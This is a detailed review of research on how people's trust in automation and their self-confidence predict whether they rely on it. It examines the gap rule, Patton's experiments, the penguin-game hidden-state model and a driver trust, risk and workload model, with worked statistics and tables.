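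If the group whose assistant started out better really did keep trusting it more, none of the updates above explains why. With s at 0.05 per trial, the first 50 trials would have almost no influence by the end, and the people whose assistant had improved should have trusted it more than the others did. In Guo and Yang's model, the order of outcomes does not matter. Both groups saw about 225 correct recommendations and 75 wrong ones, so they should have ended with equal trust if they began with equal trust. Perhaps people form an opinion early and then pay less attention.

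### What changes self-confidence

Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) varied the reliability of automation in a simulation based on a real heat exchanger. People trusted the automation more when it was more reliable, but their self-confidence did not depend on its reliability. This fits Gao and Lee's assumption, because an automation failure is not evidence about the operator's own skill.

The colour experiments mostly agree. In Holland and Neyedli's study, people's answers became more accurate as the assistant improved and less accurate as it deteriorated, but self-confidence stayed level in both groups. If people had taken personal credit for the joint result, their self-confidence would have risen as the assistant improved. Self-confidence also stayed level in the 2024 experiment by Holland, Perry and Neyedli, where people answered first alone and then again after seeing the recommendation.

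One result suggests that the automation influences self-confidence. In the *Human Factors* study, self-confidence rose steadily among people whose aid started at 70% reliability, but not among those whose aid started at 50%, although both groups did the same colour task (partial eta squared of 0.064 for the difference in pattern). The researchers recruited the groups separately, so other differences between them might explain the result. Douglas Wiegmann and colleagues also reported in 2001 that self-confidence rose and fell with an aid's reliability.

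In the first experiment of Patton (2023), *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, self-confidence was the same in an easier and a harder version of a warehouse task. This gives little support to the idea that manual performance drives self-confidence, because self-confidence should have dropped if the harder version made people perform worse. Operators in See's study, however, gained self-confidence when they worked by hand, so direct experience of manual control may matter more than a change in difficulty.

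Researchers have largely not tested whether trust and self-confidence change at the same rate. A fair comparison would lower automatic and manual capability by the same amount, make both declines equally evident, and measure which rating changed faster. De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) studied how errors in route planning affect both trust and self-confidence. Yang and colleagues cite them in support of the gap rule, but that rule concerns the choice of mode and doesn't establish how fast trust or self-confidence changes.

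### Consequences for a change of control

Gradual change still describes group averages, but individuals may change their beliefs in jumps. In the earlier worked example, where a fault lowered the controller's capability from 1 to 0.2, the operator took over at step 4. An operator whose belief drops straight to 0.2 at step 1 would take over at step 2, and one who does not react until step 3 would take over at step 4. Operators with identical thresholds would then take over at different times, and some might never react to a small fault.

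Trust probably does not rise and fall at the same speed, although the usual evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks. If trust in the worked run fell at the same rate as before but rose at half that rate, the operator would still take over at step 4 but return to automation at step 17 instead of step 11. Stabilisation would also delay the takeover if the operator had long experience of a good controller.

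The assumption that automation failures do not affect self-confidence is better supported, but a small exception could change the prediction. If the fault also lowered self-confidence from 0.7 to 0.6, the gap at step 4 would be −0.25 instead of −0.35. It would not reach the threshold of −0.27, so the operator would leave the faulty controller on until it recovered. An upset to both modes can also trigger a takeover if trust and self-confidence change at different rates, as in the earlier example.

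## Tests of whether the gap predicts reliance

Even if trust and self-confidence change much as the models assume, the gap rule could still fail at the last step, where the difference between them decides who has control. That step rests on four premises:

1. Trust and self-confidence share a scale and a zero point, so equal ratings mean that the person is indifferent between the two modes.
2. Only the difference between the ratings matters, not how high they are.
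3. The attitudes behind the ratings cause the choice.
4. Nothing else has much influence on it.

A model can predict reliance fairly well when one of these is false, so each needs its own test.

### Who switches the automation on

Patton ran three experiments in which people did a task by hand and with an aid, and then chose whether to have the aid. In the first, about 150 students managed a simulated warehouse. They had three seconds to dispatch a truck once it was full, while also matching package barcodes. The aid was an alert that displayed "DISPATCH" over the full truck. It missed one truck in 15 and gave one false alarm, which made it about 86% reliable. Each student chose twice whether to have the alert on for a whole block of trials, once with easy barcodes and once with hard ones.

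Patton sorted the students into groups by how often they chose the alert and compared the groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test. The test ranks everyone on a rating and measures how far apart the groups' average ranks are, so a larger statistic means a clearer separation.

| Rating | Test statistic | Which groups differed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 19.33 | All three, though only narrowly between one use and two |
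| Self-confidence | 13.87 | All three |
| Trust | 7.99 | Only the students who never used the alert, whose trust was lower |

The gap therefore predicted reliance better than either rating alone. But these statistics correspond to only about 14%, 10% and 6% of the variation in ranks, and Patton did not test whether the gap's advantage over self-confidence could be due to chance.

The other two experiments used a harder task. People recruited online steered a ship among numbered ships and had to work out which one was hunting or shadowing them. The aid highlighted suspicious ships in yellow or red. In the second experiment, with 50 people and between 5 and 20 ships, the aid raised accuracy from 26% to 43%. The third had 86 people and 2, 15 or 28 ships. In the final blocks of both experiments, participants could switch the aid on or off for each trial.

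| Correlation with use of the aid | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Self-confidence | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Gap | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The correlation of 0.27 falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Some people in that experiment had high trust and low self-confidence but never used the aid, while others had low trust and high self-confidence and used it anyway. The correlation of 0.32 is significant but explains only about 10% of the variance in use.

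Trust alone usually predicts reliance less well than the gap between trust and self-confidence. Patton averaged the correlations between trust and use of automation across published studies and got 0.15, so trust explained about 2% of the variance in use. Patton and Wickens also concluded in *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024) that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. The correlations listed for Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment are negative, between −0.17 and −0.23, which makes their later decision to add self-confidence look sensible.

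The gap between trust and self-confidence was not a strong predictor of reliance when Williams and colleagues tested it on data from 340 people. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the gap rule scored 0.58. Their own model, which lets trust and self-confidence affect each other, scored 0.72.

### A common scale and a common zero

Patton measured trust with four questions, including whether the person could predict the system and count on it. Patton measured self-confidence with only one question, about doing the task without automation, so the two scores may not be comparable.

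If the two shared a zero point, everyone with a positive gap would use the aid and everyone with a negative gap would not. The reported averages and spreads allow a rough estimate of how many people had a positive gap, assuming the gaps follow a bell curve.

| Experiment | Mean gap | Use predicted by the plain rule | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, warehouse (ratings from 1 to 10) | −1.0 | 34% | 55% to 60% |
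| Second, 5 to 20 ships (ratings from 1 to 5) | 0.62 | 73% | 52% to 63% |
| Third, 2 ships (ratings from 1 to 5) | −0.11 | 45% | 45% |
| Third, 15 ships | 0.91 | 77% | 78% |
| Third, 28 ships | 1.18 | 84% | 83% |

In the third experiment, the rule predicted very closely how many people would use the aid, but it predicted poorly which people would. With two ships, the correlation between a person's gap and their use of the aid was close to zero (0.12 in Patton's text, 0.05 in the table).

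In the warehouse, far more students used the alert than the rule predicts. One likely reason is that they still dispatched every truck themselves and could ignore the alert, so even someone with little trust in it risked little by using it. In the second experiment, the aid was off by default, which may have reduced its use.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, made the ratings of trust and self-confidence more comparable by asking one five-point question about each. Eighty students inspected products for faults, judging by the lengths of bars in a picture. They worked first alone and then with an aid that showed a red "Sort out" or a green "Pass". Half had a strong aid that was right 90% of the time, and half had a weak one that was right 70% of the time.

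The experiment measured skill as d′, which is how well someone tells faulty products from intact ones, regardless of which answer they tend to favour. The students scored 1.79 alone, between the weak aid's 1.05 and the strong aid's 2.6. After training, average trust in the weak aid was 2.53, well below the average self-confidence of 3.48. The plain rule predicts that these students would ignore the weak aid, but they partly followed it.

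Wiczorek and Meyer measured this by how far a cue shifted a student's cut-off, the point at which the bars were long or short enough to count as a fault. They argued that students with the weak aid should have ignored it because their own judgement was better, but that is not quite right if the aid's mistakes were unrelated to the student's. An aid that is right 70% of the time still provides some information, and a student with a d′ of 1.79 does best by shifting the cut-off a little in the direction of the cue. The standard formula gives the ideal shift as ln(0.7/0.3)/1.79 = 0.47.

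| Aid | Ideal shift | Actual shift with feedback (red cue, green cue) | Actual shift without feedback (red cue, green cue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.47 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.2 |
| Strong | 1.23 | 1.1, 1.2 | 0.8, 0.6 |

By this calculation, most students with the weak aid gave it roughly the weight it deserved. Shifts of this size should have raised the students' d′ slightly, but it fell to 1.6, so their own judgements probably became less careful during the 200 trials with the aid.

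The gap rule does not account for partial weight because it was designed for operators who must choose one mode or the other. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, feeling that they should make some use of the help they are given and also contribute something themselves.

Patton replies that the result probably reflects individual differences, and that it makes the rule an imperfect predictor without refuting it. Individual differences could explain the averages if some students trusted the weak aid more than themselves and accounted for much of the reliance on it. Testing this would require comparing each student's gap with that student's behaviour. The reply works less well for Wiczorek and Meyer's finding that students with more self-confidence followed the aid no less than the others did, because that finding concerns individuals rather than averages.

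### Whether only the difference matters

In the table of correlations above, the gap predicts use about equally well in both ship experiments, but nearly all of its predictive value comes from trust in the second experiment and most of it comes from self-confidence in the third. If only the gap mattered, a one-point rise in trust and a one-point rise in self-confidence should have equal and opposite effects on use.

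Patton tested this more directly in the third experiment with a logistic regression, which estimates how each rating changes the odds of using the aid. The weights were 0.39 for trust and −0.53 for self-confidence, so one more point of trust multiplied the odds by about 1.48, and one more point of self-confidence multiplied them by 0.59. Raising both by a point, which leaves the gap unchanged, would lower a 50% chance of using the aid to about 47%. This departure from the rule is small, and the standard errors (0.18 and 0.14) are large enough that the two weights could be equal in size.

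A second version of the regression added an interaction between trust and self-confidence, which was significant (−0.40, p < 0.01). Trust made less difference to people who were more confident in themselves. This result is harder to reconcile with the gap rule, under which a one-point increase in trust should have the same effect at every level of self-confidence.

Patton also raises a statistical objection to subtracting the ratings, drawn from work by Lee Cronbach and Jeffrey Edwards on difference scores. Each rating contains some random error, and subtracting one from the other removes what they have in common but combines their errors. Suppose 80% of the variance in each rating reflects real differences between people and the rest is error. If the ratings also correlate at 0.59, as they did at Tsukuba, only about 51% of the variance in the gap reflects such differences. A weak correlation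 between the gap and reliance may therefore understate the true relation.

To avoid calculating the gap by subtraction, Patton asked participants how far they agreed that the automation was better than them at the task, and that they were better than the automation. The combined answers had a correlation of 0.24 with use, compared with 0.32 for the gap, so error from subtraction was apparently not the main problem. The new questions also measured beliefs about relative capability, which Gao and Lee distinguish from attitudes, so they may have left out part of what trust contributes.

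People who rate both themselves and the machine highly are a useful test because their gap is near zero. Abdul Rani, Sinclair and Case (2000), in *Human mismatches and preferences for automation*, asked 12 skilled machinists and 16 engineering students how much automation they would like, from 1 (fully manual) to 10 (fully automated). Their preferences were not significantly related to trust or self-confidence. Abdul Rani and colleagues therefore suggest that operators high in both "might also prefer a high level of automation".

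Williams and colleagues later cited this as evidence that such operators tend to prefer more automation, but the data don't support so strong a claim. Abdul Rani and colleagues did not report a separate result for people high in both. With 28 people, a correlation has to be about 0.37 to reach significance, so they would probably have missed one as strong as the 0.32 in Patton's third experiment. They also asked about a general preference and did not have participants choose a mode for a particular job.

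### Whether the ratings cause the choice

All three of Patton's experiments share the timing problem in Lee and Moray's, in that people rated trust and self-confidence after they had chosen. Patton did this on purpose, because asking about trust before the choice might have made students give it more weight. But the choice could then have affected the ratings. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a study of people who matched faces with the help of an algorithm, gives the same warning about its first experiment, which asked for opinions of the aid only at the end.

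Wiczorek and Meyer collected their ratings in a better order, before the 200 test trials. Students rated their self-confidence after working alone and their trust after training with the aid. Trust predicted reliance in Meyer's narrow sense, here following the green cue (r = 0.31), but not whether students followed the red cue. Self-confidence predicted neither.

Even the correlation of 0.31 is weak evidence on whether trust causes reliance. It pools students who had the strong aid with those who had the weak one, and the strong aid produced both more trust and more reliance. The reported averages and spreads imply that this difference between the aids would by itself give a correlation of about 0.25, even if trust had no effect on reliance among students with the same aid.

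To show that self-confidence causes the choice, an experimenter would have to change self-confidence alone. Patton tried something similar with perceived difficulty. One group had trials with 2 ships before facing 15, and the other had trials with 28, in the hope that the first group would find 15 harder. But the two groups rated the difficulty about the same (3.97 and 4.15 out of 5), so the experiment could not show whether perceived difficulty affects the choice.

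However, increasing the number of ships from 2 to 15 lowered self-confidence from 3.31 to 2.43, while trust stayed at about 3.2 and use of the aid rose from 45% to 78%. This is the closest the dissertation comes to experimental evidence for the gap rule, because the experimenter changed the task, and both the gap and use of the aid moved in the predicted direction. But the extra ships could also have made people want help directly, rather than by lowering their self-confidence.

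### Influences outside the gap

The regressions from the third experiment suggest that the number of ships had its own effect on use of the aid. When Patton added it to the model, it predicted use independently of self-confidence, and trust stopped being significant. Its weight of 0.06 per ship means that going from 2 ships to 15 multiplied the odds of using the aid by about 2.2, while the accompanying fall in self-confidence multiplied them by only about 1.5.

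Patton's abstract attributes part of this effect to perceived workload, but neither perceived workload nor perceived difficulty was a significant predictor in the regressions, and ratings of difficulty had almost no correlation with use (−0.009). The abstract's claim is based on averages, which show that perceived difficulty and use both rose sharply between 2 and 15 ships and changed little between 15 and 28. But self-confidence fell sharply over the same range and also changed little after that, so it could explain the rise in use just as well. In the second experiment, people who did badly on their own were no more likely to switch on the aid (r = 0.007).

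The warehouse experiment is a clearer case, because the order in which students tried the two methods changed their choices but barely changed the gap. Some students first worked by hand and then with the alert, and others did the reverse. When they could choose, the first group used the alert 65% of the time and the second 51% (p = 0.04), yet their gaps were −1.00 and −1.03. Patton suggests that students who began by hand noticed more clearly how much the alert helped. If so, that impression affected their choices without showing up in either rating. Harder barcodes did not significantly change how often students used the alert, perhaps because it did not help with barcodes.

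Professionals also respond to the task. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 US Army aviators at the Army's aeromedical laboratory. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators did four jobs at once and could automate any of them at any time. The system prompted them to automate when their performance dropped. They rated their general tendency to trust automation before the trials, and their trust in this automation after each one.

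Neither rating predicted how long they left the automation on. The automation's reliability, 70% or 90%, made no difference either, but the job did:

| Job | Trials in which aviators automated it without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 of 68 |
| Tracking a target | 51 of 68 |
| Communications | 25 of 68 |
| Monitoring systems | 24 of 68 |

Aviators were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload. Ranes and colleagues conclude that aviators' behaviour does not always match their beliefs, and that trust questionnaires alone are not enough to predict it.

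This does not refute the gap rule, because the study did not measure self-confidence. An aviator might well feel surer of handling the radio than of tracking a moving target with a joystick while doing three other things. The gap would then be larger for tracking, and the rule would predict the differences between jobs. The trust ratings also covered the automation as a whole, but trust could differ from job to job. A relation between trust and use would also have to be quite strong to show up among only 17 people. The result does count against any model that predicts use from trust alone.

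### What a bias or unequal weights can rescue

Someone who wants to keep the rule can make it more flexible. In general form, a person uses the automation when

a × trust − b × self-confidence + c > 0

The plain rule sets a and b to 1 and c to 0. Lee and Moray's equation already has a term for individual bias, which corresponds to c. The table below shows the results of applying three versions of the rule to Wiczorek and Meyer's averages, to the two-ship condition of Patton's third experiment, and to two invented people. A positive number means the rule predicts use of the automation.

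| Case | Trust | Self-confidence | Plain rule | With a bias (c = 1) | With more weight on trust (a = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak aid | 2.53 | 3.48 | −0.95 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Strong aid | 3.35 | 3.48 | −0.13 | 0.87 | 1.21 |
| Two ships | 3.20 | 3.31 | −0.11 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| High in both | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Low in both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

Either change is enough to make the rule predict use of the weak aid. Abdul Rani and colleagues suggested that people high in both trust and self-confidence lean towards automation more than people low in both. The rule also predicts this difference if trust is given extra weight, but not if only a bias is added.

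Neither repair carries over to other experiments. With a bias of 1, the spread of gaps in the two-ship condition implies that about 82% of people would use the aid, but 45% did. The warehouse experiment would need a bias of about 1.5 on its ten-point scale. The Tsukuba operators mostly worked by hand even when their gap was positive, so their bias would have to be negative. The weights also conflict, because predicting use of the weak aid without any bias requires trust to count at least 1.38 times as much as self-confidence, and in Patton's regression it counted only 0.74 times as much.

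Some of this variation is reasonable. Switching on an alert is a smaller commitment than handing over a pump, so the bias could plausibly differ between them. But we can't tell from the ratings whether c measures a preference for automation or corrects for two scales with different zero points. If people are modest about themselves, so that a 3 for self-confidence means as much as a 4 for trust, c must be −1 even when nobody has a preference. Similarly, a and b may measure how strongly each attitude affects the choice, or only convert one scale's units into the other's.

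Once c can differ between people and settings, the rule no longer predicts how much anyone will use automation. The order effect in the warehouse, for instance, would be explained by a separate c for each order of training. The rule still predicts how a person's use will change if their c stays the same. A rise in trust should never reduce use, and a rise in self-confidence should never increase it. With fixed weights, a one-point rise in trust should also have the same effect at every level of self-confidence, but the interaction in Patton's third experiment puts this in doubt.

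A test of the flexible rule would therefore follow the same people over time. Suppose an operator's choices on the first day imply equal weights and a c of 1. With trust of 3 and self-confidence of 3.5, the sum is 0.5, so the operator should use the automation. If a fault on the second day lowers trust to 2, the sum becomes −0.5, and the operator should take over. Keeping the automation on would contradict the rule, unless the modeller added a threshold or changed c after seeing the result.

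## Models that add coupling, risk and workload

Williams and colleagues gave each combination of trust and self-confidence its own probability of reliance, whereas changing the bias or the weights still leaves reliance dependent on a single sum. In their model, self-confidence can also affect how trust changes, and vice versa, which modellers call coupling. Jeevanandam and Jain kept the thresholds but applied them to trust, perceived risk and workload, and left out self-confidence.

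### The penguin game

Williams and colleagues collected their data with an online game. Players used the mouse to steer a penguin home, trying to get it there quickly without hitting any of six obstacles. Before each of ten trials they chose whether to switch on an "automation assistant", and after each trial they rated their trust in it and their self-confidence from 0 to 100.

The assistant only multiplied the player's mouse input by a fixed number. Values from 0.7 to 0.9 damped the player's movements, and values from 1.3 to 1.5 amplified them. A middle band ran from 1.0 to 1.2, and a value of 1.0 left the input unchanged. Each player had one value for the first five trials and a value from a different band for the last five. Damping might steady a player who overreacted but hinder one who already steered well.

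Williams and colleagues recruited 367 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They removed 27 who seemed to have dragged the penguin across the screen without trying to avoid anything, which left 340 players and 3,400 trials.

Players kept steering while the assistant was on, so they did not face the choice between manual and automatic control that operators had with the pasteurisation pump. The gap rule also requires a rating of confidence in playing without the assistant, but the instructions defined self-confidence as confidence "in oneself and in one's powers and abilities". Someone who had just done well with the assistant's help might therefore report a high value.

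Collisions lowered self-confidence. Ratings were 7.5 points lower with one collision than with none, and 24.7 points lower with five. Collisions had no reliable effect on trust. Trust ratings varied most with whether the assistant had been on, and were 28.7 points higher when it had. Players may have switched on the assistant because they trusted it, but the instructions also defined trust as "assured reliance", which may have led players who had just relied on the assistant to report more trust.

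### Four hidden states

In the model, trust and self-confidence are each either high or low at any moment, which makes four combinations. These states are hidden, so the modeller has to infer them from what people do and report. Engineers call this a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the latest event, so how long someone has been in a state makes no difference.

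An event in this model is a combination of three things:

- whether the number of collisions fell, stayed the same or rose since the previous trial
- whether the time taken fell or rose
- which band the assistant's multiplier was in

That makes 18 possible events. For each event and each of the four combinations of states, the model has one probability that trust will be high next and another that self-confidence will be high next, which makes 18 × 4 × 2 = 144 transition probabilities. Eight more parameters bring the total to 152. Four give the probability of using the assistant in each combination, two link the self-confidence state to the ratings, and two describe the start of the game, when the probability was 81% that trust was high and 61% that self-confidence was low.

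Events record only changes in performance, so a player who goes from six collisions to five counts the same as one who goes from one to none. Williams and colleagues also tried models based on absolute performance, but these predicted less well, and a model with both would have needed many more parameters.

### How often people rely in each state

| Trust | Self-confidence | Probability of using the assistant | Prediction of the gap rule |
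|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 51% | No preference |
| Low | High | 10% | Assistant off |
| High | Low | 50% | Assistant on |
| High | High | 89% | No preference |

The top two rows fit the gap rule and the bottom two contradict it. Players with high trust and low self-confidence had the largest gap, yet they used the assistant only half the time. Players high in both had a gap near zero but used the assistant nearly always, as Abdul Rani and colleagues had suggested they might. Their frequent use is less surprising in a game where the player still steers with the assistant on, because a confident player gives up little by switching it on.

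According to the table, trust matters a great deal when self-confidence is high and not at all when it is low. Patton's third experiment found an interaction in the opposite direction, with trust making less difference to more confident people. The two studies used different tasks and asked different questions about self-confidence. Still, a modeller adding an interaction to the gap rule could not tell from them which sign to give it.

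### Credit and blame

With coupling, the same event can change trust differently depending on a person's self-confidence. The next table shows the probability that a player with low trust moves to high trust. "Better" means fewer collisions and a shorter time, and "worse" means more collisions and a longer time.

| Assistant's multiplier | Better, low self-confidence | Better, high self-confidence | Worse, low self-confidence | Worse, high self-confidence |
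|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.6% | 0.3% | 99.9% | 0.7% |
| 1.3 to 1.5 | 55.3% | 0.0% | 98.4% | 1.5% |

When a player distrusts a damping assistant and then improves, the probability that the player comes to trust it is 99.8% if their self-confidence is low and 0.1% if it is high. Williams and colleagues explain this difference with attribution theory, which deals with how people explain successes and failures. They suggest that players with low self-confidence credit the assistant for the improvement, while confident players do not. Trust also rises among players with low self-confidence when performance gets worse, and Williams and colleagues take this to mean that these players blame themselves.

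Williams and colleagues inferred whom players credited or blamed from changes in trust, without asking them. According to a poster on the project, they took a rise in trust after an improvement to mean that the player credited the automation, and a fall to mean that the player credited themselves. Other explanations fit equally well. For example, a player who has just done badly may simply hope that the assistant will help next time.

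The probabilities are also doubtful. Among unsure players who improved, the chance of gaining trust falls from 99.8% to 1.6% and then rises to 55.3% as the multiplier increases, a pattern that no obvious theory of how players assign credit predicts. The middle band may combine players who had assistance with players who had none. The multiplier was 1 whenever a player left the assistant off, so the band includes those players if Williams and colleagues classified trials by the multiplier in force.

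Sparse data probably contribute as well. The 340 players provide 3,060 transitions between trials, an average of about 43 for each pairing of an event with a combination of states. Under the model, players with low self-confidence use the assistant equally often whether their trust is high or low, so their choices on a given trial reveal almost nothing about their trust. The only other evidence comes from later trials on which their self-confidence has risen, and after most events it seldom rose. Williams and colleagues got nearly identical values when they fitted the model repeatedly, which shows only that their algorithm kept finding the same solution for these data. Data from another 340 players could still produce quite different probabilities.

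The article's text and tables disagree about one case, players with high trust who do worse with a multiplier of 1.0 or more. According to the text, these players very probably lose trust, whatever their self-confidence. In the tables, those with low self-confidence lose it more than 99% of the time, but confident players have at least a 94% chance of keeping it. If the tables are right, self-confidence makes more difference here than the text suggests.

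### The model against the gap

Williams and colleagues compared the two approaches by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve shows, at each cut-off, how many uses of the assistant a method correctly predicts and how many false alarms it gives. The AUC is the probability that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen trial on which a player used the assistant than to a randomly chosen trial on which a player did not. For example, if players used the assistant at gaps of 30 and −5 and left it off at gaps of 20 and −15, the gap ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

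The model's AUC was 0.72 and the gap's was 0.58, where guessing would give 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same bias to every gap would leave the 0.58 unchanged. A misplaced zero point therefore cannot explain the gap's lower AUC.

The comparison favours the model in other respects. The model had 152 fitted parameters, while the gap had none, not even separate weights for trust and self-confidence. The curves also seem to be based on the same 340 players whose data Williams and colleagues used to fit the model.

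Testing the model on the same data used to fit it probably did not inflate the result much. Williams and colleagues also fitted the model to half the players and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves, and did this five times. Their reported likelihoods imply that the model gave what a player did and reported on a trial an average probability (geometric mean) of about 36% when fitted to all the data, and about 35% for players it had not been fitted to. Guessing would give 25%. But they did not report the AUC for those new players, which the comparison needs.

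A larger concern is that the method uses the player's choice, along with a self-confidence rating, to update the probabilities of the four combinations after each trial. If all four start at 25% and the player switches the assistant on, high trust with high self-confidence becomes the most probable combination, at 44%. If the player leaves it off, low trust with high self-confidence becomes the most probable, at 45%. The method predicts reliance from the most probable combination, so the predicted chance of reliance would be 89% in the first case and 10% in the second.

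Williams and colleagues do not say whether the update included the choice on the trial being predicted, which would have given the model the answer in advance. Another of their results suggests it did not. The update also uses the self-confidence rating, which matches the hidden state more than 90% of the time under the model. If the update had included the current trial's rating, the model should have reproduced the ratings very well, but its AUC for high or low self-confidence was only 0.62.

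However, the update does use choices from earlier trials, and the prediction from the gap did not. Someone who has had the assistant on for four trials will probably have it on for the fifth, if only out of habit. Lee and Moray included past use in their 1994 equation for this reason. A fairer comparison would have combined the gap with the previous choice, or at least included the rule "same as last time" as a baseline.

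Trust alone would have been another useful baseline. If the four combinations were equally common and an observer knew each player's combination, the reliance probabilities in the earlier table would imply an AUC of 0.80 for the full set of four probabilities, 0.69 for trust alone and 0.65 for the gap between trust and self-confidence. Subtracting self-confidence would make the prediction worse in this game because, among players who trust the assistant, it ranks the unsure above the confident.

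None of this establishes that coupling produced the advantage. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the AUC cannot show which feature of the model was responsible, although their conclusion credits coupling. They could have tested coupling's contribution by fitting a version in which trust and self-confidence change independently. That version would need 72 transition probabilities instead of 144 and could keep the same four probabilities of reliance. If it predicted new players' choices just as well, something other than coupling would have to explain the advantage.

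### Trust, risk and workload in an automated car

Jeevanandam and Jain's model, published in November 2025, describes drivers of a simulated car that could steer and control its own speed. Sixteen people drove it along a city route, watched the road and switched the automation on or off whenever they liked. In places, construction workers blocked the lane, so the car had to move to the other side of the road. While the car waited at certain intersections, drivers rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload.

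Each rating has its own equation, which advances once a second. For trust it is:

T(k + 1) = a × T(k) + b × d(k) + c

Here d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, a is the inertia of trust, like 1 − s in the first-order update, and b is the effect of the construction zone. When a is below 1, trust levels off at a value that depends partly on c, although Jeevanandam and Jain interpret a positive c as a steady upward trend.

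With invented values of a = 0.95, b = −0.02 and c = 0.04, trust settles at 0.8 on an ordinary road and falls towards 0.4 in a construction zone. If the driver's threshold is 0.6, trust drops below it after 14 seconds, so it stays above the threshold if the driver gets through the zone in ten.

The driver uses the automation if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. The driver takes over only when all three conditions fail. Someone whose trust has fallen to 0.5 may leave the automation on because the road still seems safe. Strangely, the rule also implies that a driver with trust just above the threshold will keep using the automation even if they think a crash is almost certain.

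The model has three parameters for each of its three states, plus three thresholds, for a total of 12. Jeevanandam and Jain estimated them separately for each driver, from about eight minutes of driving. They assumed that the three states do not affect one another, because earlier work had found only weak coupling between trust and workload. In *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Akash, Jain and Misu (2020) had modelled trust and workload as coupled, because information that helps drivers judge how far to trust a car can also overload them.

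### Which drivers the model fits

To check the fit, Jeevanandam and Jain started each simulation from the driver's first ratings and then used only the road conditions. They counted a driver as well represented if the typical error for all three ratings was at most 10 points out of 100 and the simulated driver was in the right mode more than 80% of the time. Nine of the 16 drivers met the standard for ratings and 13 met the standard for reliance, but only seven met both.

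| Threshold that the simulated driver crossed | Drivers | Time in the right mode |
|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 6 | 61% to 89% |
| Risk only | 3 | 59% to 87% |
| Trust and risk | 2 | 80% to 81% |
| Trust and workload | 1 | 91% |
| None | 4 | 52% to 100% |

The last row makes the count of 13 less impressive. In these four simulations no simulated state crossed a threshold, so the simulated driver stayed in one mode for the whole drive. Two of the simulations were right 100% of the time, so those real drivers never changed mode either. A third was right 90% of the time. These three count as successes for reliance but provide no evidence that trust, risk or workload affects it. The fourth was right only 52% of the time, and its estimates were also off by 15 points for that driver's trust and 19 for perceived risk.

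A model can also predict a driver's mode well while estimating their attitudes poorly. The model was right about driver 10's mode 81% of the time, but it was typically off by 20 points on their trust and 29 on their perceived risk. Jeevanandam and Jain do not report how well they would have done by always predicting each driver's more common mode, so it is hard to say how good 81% is.

For the seven drivers who met both standards, the researchers estimated the parameters again from the first half of the drive and predicted the second half. The model was right between 36% and 100% of the time, and above 80% for four drivers. It predicted all three of driver 03's takeovers after about five minutes of data. It was right only 41% of the time for driver 01, probably in part because this driver's workload ratings did not change in the first half, which left no way to estimate how workload responds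 to construction. The model already fitted these seven drivers best, so the results would probably be worse for the rest.

Workload influenced reliance for only one driver. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that watching the car was not demanding enough, since drivers had no other task. Participants in Patton's ship study and the aviators, who did four jobs at once, were under much more pressure.

### A follow-up with decision trees

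Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, replaced the "or" rule with a small decision tree for each driver, which can combine conditions. For example, one driver was more likely to use the automation when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65. The study had 20 drivers, who apparently included the original 16, so it is not an independent test.

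They estimated each driver's model from the first part of the drive and predicted reliance in the rest. Without any new information about the driver, the average AUC was about 0.68. When they kept updating the estimates with the driver's actual reliance and latest ratings, it rose to 0.74 for predictions 15 seconds ahead and 0.82 for predictions a minute ahead. The higher AUC for the longer forecasts is odd, but they may have covered a slightly different part of the drive, and results varied widely between drivers.

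Updating produced an improvement of about 0.07 to 0.14. In the penguin game, the advantage of Williams and colleagues' model over the gap was also 0.14, and that model could use the players' earlier choices. Those choices might account for much of that advantage, although the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

### What the driving model leaves out

The drivers rated their ability to handle the simulator after a practice drive, but the 2025 model does not include self-confidence, so it cannot represent a driver who keeps the automation on because they doubt they could get past the construction workers themselves. Perceived risk cannot substitute for self-confidence, because drivers were asked "What is the current risk of an accident?", which does not distinguish between the car's driving and their own. In the model, high risk can only be a reason to take over, even though it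 gives a nervous driver a reason to leave the automation on.

The automation also never failed in either study, although the drivers did not know that it wouldn't, and only the road changed. The results therefore do not show how trust falls after a fault or recovers from one, which was the subject of Lee and Moray's experiments and the Gao and Lee model. An engineer could add faults to the equations as another input, but would need new data to estimate their effect.

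The driver's choice also does not affect what they learn. The 2025 equation for trust is the same whether the automation is on or off, so the automation's performance is never hidden from the driver, and reliance does not feed back into trust. Jeevanandam and Jain planned to relax this assumption in later work.

### What each structure can represent

| | Gao and Lee | Williams and colleagues | Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025 |
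|---|---|---|---|
| States | Trust and self-confidence, on a continuous scale | Trust and self-confidence, each high or low | Trust, risk and workload, on a continuous scale |
| What changes them | Capability of each mode, if visible | Changes in the player's results, and the assistant's band | Construction zones |
| Coupling between states | No | Yes | No |
| Choice of mode | Gap crosses a threshold | A probability for each combination | Any one of three conditions |
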